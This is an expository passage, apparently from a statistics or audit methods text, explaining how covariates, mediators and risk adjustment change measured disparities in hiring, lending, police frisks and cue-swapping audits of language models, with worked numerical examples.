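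Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the total effect of group on the average score as the sum of a natural direct effect and a natural indirect effect. The natural direct effect is the change in the average score if everyone's group changed from A to B while their experience stayed at what it would have been in group A. The natural indirect effect is the further change if their experience then moved to what it would have been in group B.

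To estimate them, the auditor needs to measure every common cause of group and score, of group and experience, and of experience and score. Randomly assigning the demographic cue rules out the first two kinds, since nothing else then influences which cue an application gets. The auditor still needs to measure the common causes of experience and score.

Splitting the total effect into direct and indirect effects also requires an assumption that no experiment can check. It concerns the score someone would get as a member of group B with the experience they would have had in group A, and nobody can be observed in both groups. The textbook calls this assumption "fundamentally metaphysical". The controlled direct effect avoids it because it measures how group changes the score when everyone's experience is set to the same chosen value. But it has no matching indirect effect, so an auditor who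 uses it can't split the total.

If all the conditions hold and the relations are linear with a common slope, the usual reading is right. The direct effect is the long coefficient, and the indirect effect is the slope times the group gap. When group and experience interact, meaning that a year is worth more in one group than in the other, the regression needs an extra term for the product of the two. For the applicants with slopes of 3 and 1, it becomes

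score = 44 + 8 × group + 3 × years − 2 × group × years.

The coefficient of +8 on group is the gap at zero years of experience, but no applicants have zero years. The natural direct effect is the gap at group A's average of six years, which is 8 − 2 × 6 = −4. Group B averages two fewer years, and its slope is 1, so the indirect effect is 1 × (−2) = −2. An auditor who left out the product term would have reported a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of −4.

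### How controlling for a mediator can create a gap

An unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the output can do more damage than a missing product term. Suppose a tool scores applicants only on the writing in their cover letters and ignores both group and experience. Good writers are equally common in the two groups. In the past, employers hired good writers sooner, which gave them two extra years of experience, and hired members of group B later, which cost them two years. The causes run like this:

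group → experience ← writing ability → score

No arrow leads from group to score, directly or through experience. The auditor has data on everything except writing ability.

| Group | Writing ability (unrecorded) | Years of experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | 4 | 50 |
| A | Strong | 6 | 60 |
| B | Weak | 2 | 50 |
| B | Strong | 4 | 60 |

Both groups average 55, so the raw gap is 0, which is the truth. The long regression fits all four rows exactly:

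predicted score = 30 + 10 × group + 5 × years of experience.

With experience as a covariate, the group coefficient wrongly implies that the tool favors group B by 10 points. This happens because applicants with equal experience differ in writing skill, which is the only thing the tool scores. Of the two applicants with four years of experience, the one from group A is a weak writer, and the one from group B is a strong writer who lost two years to past discrimination. The regression also produces a false indirect effect of 5 × (−2) = −10 points, which cancels the false direct effect.

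The same error can hide a real penalty. If the tool also took 10 points off every applicant from group B, the raw gap would be −10 and the adjusted gap would be 0.

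## When does controlling for a covariate hide a real disparity?

In the cover-letter example, controlling for experience gave a wrong answer because the auditor had no data on writing ability. A covariate can hide a disparity even when the data are complete and the regression describes the decisions perfectly. The standard example is a Supreme Court case from 1971.

In 1955 the Duke Power Company, an electric utility in North Carolina, began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which left few of its Black employees eligible. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal regardless of the company's motive. *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, quotes the ruling that good intent does not excuse procedures that act as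 "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job.

If an auditor regressed promotion on race and controlled for education, the racial gap would shrink. Ian Ayres, a law professor and economist at Yale, pointed out that this would not clear the company. The gap would shrink because it came from the diploma rule, which was what the case challenged. Ayres calls this mistake included-variable bias, meaning error in the adjusted gap from controlling for a factor that does not belong in the regression. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) note in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that it gets far less attention than omitted-variable bias, and they built a method around Ayres's argument.

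### The diploma rule in numbers

*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a newer version of that work by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, turns the case into a small model. Half the employees are Black and half are white, and half of all employees have a diploma. Experience is the share of colleagues who have been at the company for less time, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and it has the same distribution in all four combinations of race and diploma status. The company promotes only employees with a diploma, each with a probability equal to their experience, so a diploma holder who has been there longer than 60% of colleagues has a 60% chance of promotion.

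Write ρ for the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. The share with a diploma is then (1 + ρ)/2 among Black employees and (1 − ρ)/2 among white employees. At any given level of experience, the gap in promotion rates is

experience × (1 + ρ)/2 − experience × (1 − ρ)/2 = experience × ρ.

Experience averages 1/2, so the average gap is ρ/2. For example, if ρ is −0.4, 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma. The company then promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of Black employees, so the gap is −20 percentage points.

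Controlling for experience leaves the gap at −20 points, because experience does not differ between the groups. If the auditor also adds the diploma and its product with experience, the demographic coefficient goes to zero in a large sample. This regression matches the company's rule exactly, and its coefficient is also correct, because the company does not use race, even though the rule still puts Black employees at a 20-point disadvantage.

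### What the auditor wants to know

Which covariates to include depends on whether the auditor wants to measure the total difference between the groups, the effect of group membership itself, or the difference that no legitimate aim justifies.

| What the auditor wants to know | Covariates that belong in the regression | Gap in the diploma example |
|---|---|---|
| Total difference between the groups | None | −20 points |
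| Influence of group membership itself | Everything the decision-maker could properly consider, except obvious stand-ins for the group | 0 |
| Difference that no legitimate aim justifies | Only what serves the aim, here experience | −20 points |

The total difference is the raw gap between groups, which can also be written as a ratio. The four-fifths rule, a common test, uses the ratio and flags a practice if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, a program that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants fails the test because the ratio is 74%. They stress that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule, although developers of hiring tools often treat it as one. The ratio in the diploma example is 15/35, or 43%.

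To test whether group membership influenced a decision, researchers control for nearly every covariate they have, which Jung and colleagues call a "kitchen sink" regression. If no relevant factor is missing, a nonzero coefficient on group membership suggests that group membership affected the decision. Courts deciding whether a government agency discriminated on purpose usually want further evidence, such as documents that reveal a motive.

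The unjustified difference is the hardest to measure because someone has to decide what the aim is and which covariates serve it. The Court did that in *Griggs* by ruling out the diploma. In the example, the unjustified difference happens to equal the total. If white employees had also been at the company longer, controlling for experience would have made the unjustified difference smaller than the total.

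### Neighborhood as a control

Included-variable bias can also conceal deliberate discrimination. Under redlining, borrowers in minority neighborhoods could not get mortgages or federal loan insurance. Suppose a lender rejects everyone in one district and approves 80% of applicants elsewhere, and that 70% of Black applicants but only 10% of white applicants live in the district. The lender then approves 24% of Black applicants and 72% of white applicants, a gap of −48 points. The gap is zero both inside and outside the district, so an auditor who controls for neighborhood will report no disparity, even if the lender drew the district's boundary to exclude Black borrowers.

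The usual rule of thumb that an audit for disparate treatment should control for everything is risky when a covariate stands in for the protected trait. The rule makes an exception for stand-ins, but people disagree about what counts as one. Vocal register is an obvious stand-in for gender. A zip code predicts race in a segregated city, but it may also legitimately help predict a house's value. The lender can object to leaving it out as omitted-variable bias, while applicants can object to including it as included-variable bias.

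### The case for more controls

There is a strong argument for adding controls. Suppose a tool screens applicants for nursing jobs and passes everyone with a nursing license and no others. If 80% of group A's applicants and 40% of group B's have one, the raw gap is −40 points. The tool should produce this gap because the hospital shouldn't hire unlicensed nurses, but an audit that leaves out the license would wrongly suggest that the tool is biased.

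Jung and colleagues give the example of loan officers who look at an applicant's payment history. If that history correlates with race but is missing from the auditor's data, the regression can make lending look discriminatory when it isn't. They consider such omissions normal, because auditors can rarely measure everything that matters to a decision and most of what they miss will be at least weakly related to group membership.

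The New York City Police Department raised the same objection to raw figures on its street stops. In 2006 its officers stopped half a million pedestrians, and 89% of the stops involved nonwhite people. The department asked the research organization RAND whether this pointed to bias. *Analysis of Racial Disparities* (Ridgeway, 2007) starts from that question. The share alone cannot establish whether officers were biased, because it depends on who was on the street, where police patrolled and whom victims described, as well as on how officers chose whom to stop.

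Disparate-impact law has never relied entirely on raw gaps. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights notes that in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court said the initial comparison should generally be between the people who hold the jobs and the *qualified* people in the labor market. Congress later overrode other parts of that decision. But Jung and colleagues point out that choosing who counts as qualified is much the same as choosing controls for a regression. The plaintiffs in *Griggs* could have accepted a control for experience and still won, but they could not have accepted a control for the diploma.

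### Tainted and allowable covariates

Lawyers in pay cases call a control tainted if the employer's own discrimination may have shaped it. Job grade is a typical example. Suppose a company pays $50,000 in its lower grade and $70,000 in its upper grade, which includes 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Women earn $4,000 less than men on average, but the same as men within each grade. The employer will say that the upper grade carries more responsibility, and the plaintiffs will reply that managers promoted men too readily, so controlling for grade hides the discrimination they are suing over.

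A regression of pay on gender and grade can't show whether controlling for grade hides a real disparity. To check, the auditor can regress job grade on gender and on the qualifications people had before they joined. If women end up in lower grades than men with the same qualifications, grade is suspect as a control for pay. The auditor can run the same check on managers' performance ratings when an AI tool uses them as an input.

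Researchers who study health disparities call a covariate allowable if they consider the differences in care that result from it fair. Age and severity of illness are usually allowable, because sicker patients should get more treatment. Income and type of insurance usually are not, because the researchers don't think a patient's need for surgery depends on them. Researchers make this moral judgment before they look at the data, and they can publish their list of allowable covariates so that others can dispute it.

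Once the list exists, an auditor can apply it in two ways. The earlier tool rewarded both experience and certificates, and the group coefficient was −1 with both covariates included. Suppose experience is allowable and certificates are not. If the auditor drops certificates from the regression, the adjusted gap is −3. If the auditor keeps both covariates to estimate what each is worth, then adds the 3 points that group B loses through certificates back into the gap, it is −4. The first gap is smaller because the experience coefficient picks up part of the value of certificates when they are left out, so the regression adjusts away part of a penalty that the auditor meant to count.

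Ayres proposed a compromise for partly legitimate covariates, in which the auditor includes the covariate but caps its coefficient at a level the employer can justify. If the employer can justify only 1 point per certificate instead of 3, capping the coefficient at 1 gives a gap of about −2.3, between the −3 from leaving certificates out and the −1 from including them without a cap. Jung and colleagues doubt that auditors can justify such a cap in practice.

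### Discrimination that happened earlier

A covariate is tainted when it reflects discrimination by the same employer. But the discrimination a covariate reflects often happened somewhere else, in a school or at a previous job, and the audited tool only passes it on. To measure this, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, define total discrimination as the difference in treatment between members of two groups who are equally qualified for the task. Direct discrimination is the part that remains when everything else the decision-maker sees is also the same. Systemic discrimination is the total minus the direct part.

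For example, suppose the eight applicants from earlier are all equally good at the job, and group B has less experience only because past employers turned its members away. Total discrimination is then the raw gap of −6 from the short regression, direct discrimination is the adjusted gap of −2 from the long regression, and systemic discrimination is the remaining −4. Counting all of that −4 as discrimination depends on the assumption of equal ability. If experience made people better at the job, some of those 4 points would not be discrimination under this definition.

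Experiments that change only the name on a résumé measure just the direct part. To measure the total, an auditor must know who is actually qualified. Qualification is much harder to determine than years of experience, and a company's records may not contain it.

### A regulator's list

A regulator can end arguments over which controls to use by specifying them in advance. Colorado came close to doing so for life insurance. A 2021 state law, SB 21-169, addresses unfair discrimination by insurers, and in September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance released a draft rule for testing the outside consumer data and predictive models that life insurers use (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers*, 2023).

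The draft required insurers to model approval or denial with a logistic regression, the usual kind for yes-or-no outputs. They could control only for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. The regression had one 0-or-1 variable each for Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, with race estimated from names and addresses. If any group's approval rate differed significantly, the insurer had to examine the difference further; otherwise, the testing ended there.

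The list excludes credit scores, shopping records and other consumer data whose effects the law addresses, so an insurer could not explain away a gap by controlling for them. It also excludes medical history, which life insurers have an obvious reason to consider. A gap on this test could therefore come from differences in health, so the test works better as a trigger for investigation than as a measure of unjustified disparity.

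Colorado never finalized the rule. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, wrote its own draft, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) sent the state comments on it. Insurers asked how they could report on tests that no rule yet specified, and the Colorado Division of Insurance answered in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* for reports due in December 2024. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the Division has still not adopted testing standards. Until it does, life, private car and health insurers do not have to describe such tests in their annual reports, although the state's other requirements still apply.

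### Risk-adjusted regression

A list of controls either includes a covariate or leaves it out, but most covariates are at least slightly informative about what the decision-maker legitimately wants to know. Even the diploma Duke Power required probably predicted job performance a little. Jung and colleagues therefore estimate from the data how much each covariate should count. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps.

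1. Estimate each person's risk, the probability of the outcome that the decision is about, from all the available covariates. For a lender this is the chance of default, and for an employer it could be the chance of doing the job badly.
2. Regress the decision on group membership and estimated risk, with no other covariates.
3. Calculate how far the result could move if the risk estimates were wrong.

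A regression that controls for all the covariates removes the part of the group variable that they predict. Controlling only for estimated risk removes just the part that risk predicts. A covariate that correlates with race but not with default has almost no influence on estimated risk, so controlling for risk doesn't remove a disparity that the covariate causes.

The risk model in the first step can include group membership, because leaving it out can make the risk estimates less accurate. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores gender would overestimate women's risk. A judge who treated women and men with the same records alike would then appear to treat equally risky people alike, even though the women were less risky.

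### The New York stops

The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who suspects that a stopped person has a weapon may frisk them, which means patting down their outer clothing. Frisks suit the method because their one clear purpose is to protect the officer, and the record shows whether the officer found a weapon. The data also include the time and place of each stop, the person's age, gender and race, the suspected crime, and the reasons the officer ticked on a form, such as "furtive movements" or a suspicious bulge.

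Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The 2019 version compares these rates as odds, the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk. The odds are 0.57/0.43, or 1.33, for Black pedestrians and 0.44/0.56, or 0.79, for white pedestrians, a ratio of about 1.7.

The researchers trained a model on the stops from 2008 and 2009 that included a frisk, to predict whether the officer found a weapon. They used this model to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, whether or not an officer had frisked them. They then regressed the frisk decision on race and this estimate.

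| Controls | Odds of a frisk, Black vs. white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic vs. white |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All covariates | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Odds ratios from different models are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. The newer version also shows the same pattern in percentage points.

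Adding covariates the usual way removed most of the disparity, while adjusting for risk made it larger than the raw figure. The short-and-long identity explains the increase. White pedestrians who were stopped had an estimated 2.7% chance of carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. Officers frisked riskier people somewhat more often, so risk alone would have led them to frisk white pedestrians more, but they frisked them less.

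The shrinkage in the full regression comes from covariates such as furtive movements, which correlate with race but predict weapons poorly. As an invented example, suppose that everyone stopped has the same 2% chance of carrying a weapon, and that officers frisk 80% of people they describe as furtive and 40% of the rest. If they describe 75% of Black pedestrians and 25% of white pedestrians as furtive, they will frisk 70% of Black pedestrians and 50% of white pedestrians. Controlling for furtive movements reduces this 20-point gap to zero, while controlling for risk leaves it unchanged because everyone has the same risk.

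The full regression would still be informative if the question were whether officers treated people differently *because* of race. Lawyers presented similar evidence in *Floyd v. City of New York*, in which a federal court ruled in 2013 that the department had made stops with racial animus. But "furtive" is the officer's description, recorded after the stop, so race may have influenced it. If it did, the label is a poor control for either question.

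The researchers also considered a possible defense of the higher rates, that police might have good reasons to frisk low-risk people more often in high-crime areas, such as deterring others from carrying weapons. When they controlled for precinct and type of location as well as risk, the Black-white ratio stayed at about 2.0 and the Hispanic-white ratio fell to 1.6. In the newer version, they instead divide the 76 precincts into three groups by the racial makeup of the people stopped there, and find similar disparities in each. Jung and colleagues warn against adding many more covariates, since each one added alongside risk can reintroduce included-variable bias.

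### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows the true unjustified disparity in the real stops, so the 2019 version tests the method on 10 million simulated stops generated from the real data. Each simulated person had a known chance of carrying a weapon and a known chance of being frisked. The researchers calculated both chances without using race, so the simulated stops involved no disparate treatment.

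A disparity remained at equal risk because the simulated officers, like the real ones, responded to factors that had little to do with weapons. The true odds ratios were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. In a sample of 100,000 stops, the regression with all covariates showed almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true odds ratios.

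The estimate of zero is accurate for treatment but far off for unjustified impact, as in the diploma example. But the simulation favors the new method in one respect, because the analyst's data contained nearly everything that determined the simulated frisks and weapons, apart from a little random noise. The risk model therefore had little chance to go seriously wrong. In a later test with 100 simulated datasets, the newer version used a straight-line model the researchers knew was wrong for the data. Its estimates were still close, some slightly too high and some slightly too low.

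### How wrong could the risk estimates be?

Officers see things they do not write down. If nervous answers make officers suspicious and are also more common among people carrying weapons, then the people they frisked were riskier than the officers' records suggest. A model trained on those records will overestimate the risk of people who were not frisked.

The 2019 version dealt with this by assuming one hidden yes-or-no factor. The analyst had to specify how common it was in each group, how much it raised the odds of a frisk and how much it raised the odds of finding a weapon. To choose a plausible strength, the researchers deleted 20 of the officers' tick-box reasons from the simulated data and checked how strong the hidden factor had to be to account for the resulting error. A factor that tripled both odds was more than enough. When they assumed a factor that strong in the real data, Black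 and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of a frisk than equally risky white pedestrians.

The newer version replaces this with a single number, ε, the average distance between people's true and estimated risks. Writing Rᵢ for person i's true risk and R̂ᵢ for the estimate, the assumption is

(1/n) Σ |Rᵢ − R̂ᵢ| ≤ ε.

An algorithm then looks for the true risks within this limit that make the demographic coefficient as large as possible, and for those that make it as small as possible. It considers only risks whose average among the people frisked in each group matches the rate at which officers found weapons on them, or a close estimate of that rate. The researchers' free software, documented in *Perform sensitivity analysis on a risk-adjusted regression*, returns the two extreme coefficients for the ε the analyst chooses.

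One number is easier to explain to a court or a regulator than several, but the analyst still has to decide how large an error is plausible. The researchers use 0.7 percentage points as an example of severe error, which is large when only about 1.7% of people carry weapons. In the precincts where 97% or more of those stopped were nonwhite, an error of that size could reverse the sign of the disparity or hide a disparity about ten times as large as the estimate. The citywide result is less sensitive to such errors.

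### Equal risk or equal outcomes?

Other tests also use outcomes, and they can give different results from risk-adjusted regression on the same decisions. The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test that compares how often decisions succeed for each group and requires no covariates. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender may be holding Black borrowers to a higher standard.

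Jung and colleagues show how the outcome test, which compares repayment rates among approved borrowers, can fail. Suppose that white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. A lender who approves everyone above 90% will see 95% of white borrowers and 99% of Black borrowers repay. The test suggests that Black applicants faced a higher standard, even though the lender used the same cutoff for both groups. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality, because the averages depend on borrowers far from the cutoff, while a double standard would show up at the cutoff.

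The newer version makes the same objection to comparing people by their actual outcomes, and cites Bohren, Hull and Imas among those who take that approach. In an example with the same lender and 90% cutoff, each group has 400 applicants. In group A, 200 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and 200 have a 50% chance. In group B, those numbers are 100 and 300. Among the people who would repay, the lender approves 190 of 290 in group A (66%) and 95 of 245 in group B (39%). This comparison gives a gap of −27 points, while risk-adjusted regression gives a gap of zero because the lender treats applicants with equal chances of repaying equally.

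Good borrowers in group B are more likely to be turned down, so the −27 describes something real, even though Jung and colleagues regard it as a statistical artifact. Perhaps banks never gave people in group B a chance to build a credit history, so the reliable ones look risky. Bohren, Hull and Imas would count that as systemic discrimination. The lender cannot identify these borrowers with the information it has, which is a good reason not to blame its cutoff but a weaker reason to leave the gap out of the audit.

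Controlling for risk itself can also hide a disparity. If segregated schools had really left Duke Power's Black employees less prepared for the job, a risk-adjusted regression would treat the resulting gap in promotions as justified. Such a regression measures only whether a decision serves its aim, not whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### What the method needs

Risk-adjusted regression requires a measurable aim. Recovering weapons is an unusually clear one, but even then a weapon near a school may matter more than one elsewhere. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* studied a lender whose loan examiners were assigned applications more or less at random. Their decisions showed significant bias against immigrant and older applicants when judged by long-run profit, the firm's preferred measure, but none when judged by the short-run measure the firm used to evaluate examiners.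 An auditor who adjusted for the short-run measure would probably miss this bias.

The record of outcomes must also be free of the bias that the audit is looking for. If managers rate employees from group B too low, a model trained on those ratings will underestimate how well group B's applicants would do the job. Controlling for that model's predictions then makes a hiring tool's low scores for those applicants look justified. Many decisions have no trustworthy record of outcomes. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) starts from the problem that organizations seldom know what the correct decision would have been.

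Missing cases can distort a disparity estimate as much as wrong ones. After the *Floyd* ruling, frisk rates in New York's recorded stops eventually no longer differed significantly by race, but officers had not documented every stop. When analysts adjusted for the missing stops, Black people's frisk rate was 8 to 14 percentage points higher between 2016 and 2019, according to the NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023).

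An analysis of frisks also covers only people who were already stopped, so its coefficients cannot reveal a disparity in who gets stopped. The lower weapon risk among stopped Black and Hispanic pedestrians is evidence that officers stopped them on weaker grounds, though inframarginality makes that evidence weak. Recorded stops of Black people fell by 90% between 2013 and 2022, but the NYPD Monitor's *Twentieth Report* (2024) found that the relative disparity in who was stopped had not changed.

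A risk-adjusted demographic coefficient averages the disparity across risk levels. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians at every level. Among low-risk pedestrians, they frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk pedestrians they frisked Black people more often. Which of these two groups appears worse off therefore depends on how the analyst weights the risk levels, and disparate-impact law does not specify the weights.

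Outcomes are usually available only for people the decision-maker selected. An employer, for example, learns how well someone works only after hiring them. This problem was smaller in the New York data because officers frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people they stopped, which gave the researchers outcomes across the full range of risk.

The newer version uses the same mathematics for human and machine decisions, but the difficulties differ. An auditor with full access to an AI tool can record every input it uses, so the data need not omit anything that influenced the decision, such as a nervous answer. But if the tool rejects everyone below a fixed score, there are no outcomes for those people. The auditor has to guess their risk from people who scored higher, unless the company occasionally accepts some low scorers at random.

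## What do covariates do in experiments that change only a demographic cue?

In a cue experiment, the auditor can pair every request with every cue equally often. Adding features of the original request as covariates then cannot change the demographic coefficient.

### Why features of the request drop out

Suppose an auditor sends each of two job applications to a screening tool twice, once under a name that signals group A and once under a name that signals group B. The tool first rates the writing from 1 to 10 and then scores the applicant.

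| Application | Cue | Years of experience | Tool's rating of the writing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 6 | 54 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | A | 8 | 10 | 70 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 7 | 58 |

Group A averages 62 points and group B averages 54, so the raw gap is −8. The group coefficient is still −8 when the regression includes years of experience. Under the partial regression theorem, that coefficient depends only on the scores and the residuals from predicting the group variable from experience. Each level of experience has one version from each group, so the prediction is always 0.5. The residuals are −0.5 for group A and +0.5 for group B, the same as with no covariates. Adding any other feature of the applications, or a separate 0-or-1 variable for each application, also leaves the coefficient at −8.

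Experience is still worth including because it accounts for most of the variation in scores within each group. Adding it lowers the sum of squared errors from 160 to 16 and the standard error of the group coefficient from 8.9 to 4.

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models each rate 32 made-up applicants for a job, a loan and an apartment, with one applicant for each combination of gender, race, age, citizenship and education. On a 100-point scale, hiring ratings averaged 1.14 points higher for Black applicants than for white ones, and 2.13 points higher for applicants with a degree than for those without. Among real applicants, education could be a mediator, and controlling for it could change the racial gap. In the experiment, exactly half the applicants of each race have a degree, so, as Chupilkin points out,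 the regression's racial coefficient equals the difference between the average ratings of Black and white applicants.

A covariate can explain much of the variation in a model's output without changing the demographic coefficient. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten language models to choose between two applicants for a job, and varied one applicant's race, gender and age across eight combinations. The covariates measured how much better that applicant's past job title, degree and skills fit the vacancy than the rival's did. In the finished versions of the models, the covariates alone explained 16.5% of the variation in how often the models chose the applicant, and the demographic variables alone explained 1.6%. But all eight versions of an applicant have the same skills, so controlling for skills cannot change the demographic coefficients. Those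 coefficients can also be large even though the demographic variables explain little of the variation. The models chose older applicants between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points less often than younger ones.

Some audits assign the features at random instead of pairing every request with every cue. The groups can then differ by chance, and covariates correct for that, but these differences are small in a large sample. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used about 361,000 made-up résumés with randomized work histories, education and skills. GPT gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, with and without controls for these characteristics.

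An audit with matched pairs needs no regression. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) presented the same candidate under a Black-sounding name and a white-sounding name in each pair. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, called back only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. Dividing the difference by the 24,024 pairs gives a gap of −2.12 percentage points. Among the 13 later models, the gap ranged from about zero to +3.01 points, where a positive gap favors Black-sounding names.

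This protection is lost when names are not balanced across applications. Vohra and Ravikiran found a false gap of −0.32 this way in a smaller rerun with reworded instructions. When they reassigned the names with an equal quota for every application, the estimated effects of the two rewordings on the racial gap were +0.01 and −0.01.

### Covariates that come after the cue

The tool's rating of the writing is a different kind of covariate. Both versions of each application contain exactly the same writing, but the tool rated it lower under the group B name. If the auditor adds this rating to the regression, the fit is exact:

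predicted score = 30 + 0 × group + 4 × rating.

The gap has gone from −8 to zero, even though group B applicants lost 4 points in one case and 12 in the other when only the name changed. The rating is a mediator, and the regression now attributes the whole penalty to it.

An auditor can tell the two kinds of covariate apart by checking whether the value was fixed before the cue was added. Years of experience were fixed by then, but the length and reading level of the final prompt were not, and neither were the model's intermediate outputs. This matters for hiring systems that work in stages, where a log may contain a summary, several partial ratings and a final recommendation. An auditor could use any of these as a covariate, and any of them could carry the effect of the name.

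An auditor who wants only the direct effect of the name still needs the earlier conditions about common causes of the mediator and the output, because randomizing the name does not randomize the rating.

### Four ways to signal race

Audits have usually relied on one kind of cue. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic audited Claude 2 and found advantages for applicants whom the prompt explicitly identified as non-white or non-male. Most hiring audits since then have used names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue on the same requests.

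They began with 14,440 requests for advice. Users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, or whether an employer or landlord, for example, was breaking the law. The requests contained the facts needed for an answer, and the user's race should not have affected it. The researchers then signaled race in these ways:

- **Name:** a line before the request gave the user's first name, from one of three lists of 200 names.
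- **Label:** a line before the request stated the user's race, gender or both.
- **Conversation history:** the prompt began with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real user of known race and gender.
- **Dialect:** a language model rewrote the request in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the building blocks of every translation.

This produced 14.8 million prompts. Two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B, answered them, as did a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

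The cues often gave conflicting results. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task audited for racial bias, at least two cues showed disparities in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. OLMo2, for instance, recommended salaries about 8% lower for requests in dialect than for the same requests in standard English, but with another cue it recommended slightly higher salaries for Black users than for white users.

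The researchers also counted how often one cue led to a different conclusion from most cues in the same audit. This happened in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They conclude that an audit with a single cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. This overstates the result, because the count also includes cases where one cue showed a gap and most showed none. The majority is also a questionable standard, since three of the cues are lists of names and tend to give similar results. Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine racial audits, which could mean either that dialect is the misleading cue or that it captures something names don't.

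### What the regression compares

To find out why the cues give different results, Tonneau and colleagues measured two variables that exist only after the cue is in place. The first was the model's guess of the user's race, which they collected by showing each model the prompt in a separate request and asking it to answer Black, white or unknown. The second was readability, measured by the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade needed to read a text.

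They first regressed the model's advice on its guess of race, then added the race the cue was meant to signal, then readability. Every regression had a separate 0-or-1 variable for each request, so it compared versions of the same request. The table shows the coefficient on a guess of "Black" instead of "white". For healthcare and legal advice, this is the change in the probability of a yes.

| Model and task | Guess only | With cued race | With cued race and readability |
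|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, healthcare | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| LLaMA-3.1, legal | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| LLaMA-3.1, salary | $399 | $303 | $427 |
| OLMo2, healthcare | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| OLMo2, legal | −0.015 | −0.017 | 0.048 |
| OLMo2, salary | $7 | −$72 | $339 |
| GPT-5.2, healthcare | 0.012 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.2, legal | −0.011 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5.2, salary | $1,536 | $1,334 | $1,239 |

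Nobody randomized the guess in the OLMo2 legal row. By the theorem, each coefficient uses only the part of the guess that the other variables do not predict, so it depends on which prompts led to a guess of "Black". The row therefore does not establish that the model treats Black users worse until the analyst controls for readability, and better afterwards.

How often the models recognized Black users varied greatly with the kind of cue. They recognized 65% to 99% from labels, but fewer than 2% from conversation histories. From names and dialect, OLMo2 recognized none and the other two models mostly recognized between 5% and 15%, though GPT-5.2 recognized 36% from one list of names. The kind of cue also accounted for 45% of the variance in readability.

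| Cue | Change in reading grade from the plain request |
|---|---|
| Dialect | −0.7 |
| Name | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Label | +1.6 |
| Conversation history | +4.5 to +5.1 |

OLMo2 guessed "Black" almost only when the request contained a label. The first regression therefore compares versions of a request with a recognized Black label to nearly all the other versions, whatever race they signaled. Adding cued race as a covariate removes the average difference between Black-cued and white-cued versions. The remaining contrast is mostly between Black-cued versions with a label and Black-cued versions with a name, a dialect or a history.

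Adding readability changes that contrast again, and the short-and-long identity shows by how much. In OLMo2's legal advice, each extra grade of reading level went with a rise of 0.037 in the probability of a yes, so

−0.017 = 0.048 + 0.037 × (gap in reading grade).

Prompts that drew a guess of "Black" were about 1.8 grades easier to read than comparable prompts that drew a guess of "white", probably because so many of the latter began with a long conversation. The 0.048 is an estimate of what the difference would be if reading levels were equal, so it depends on fitting a straight line from short prompts to very long ones.

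The same calculation for LLaMA's healthcare advice gives a gap of about 2.5 grades, which explains the fall from 0.081 to 0.050. Labels were again the cue LLaMA recognized best, but names produced nearly twice as many of its "Black" guesses because far more prompts used names. For GPT-5.2, most such guesses came from labels. In its healthcare advice, the guess seems to have been a proxy for the cue. The coefficient on the guess fell from 0.012 to about zero when cued race was added to the regression, and cued race had a coefficient of 0.013.

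### The missing regression

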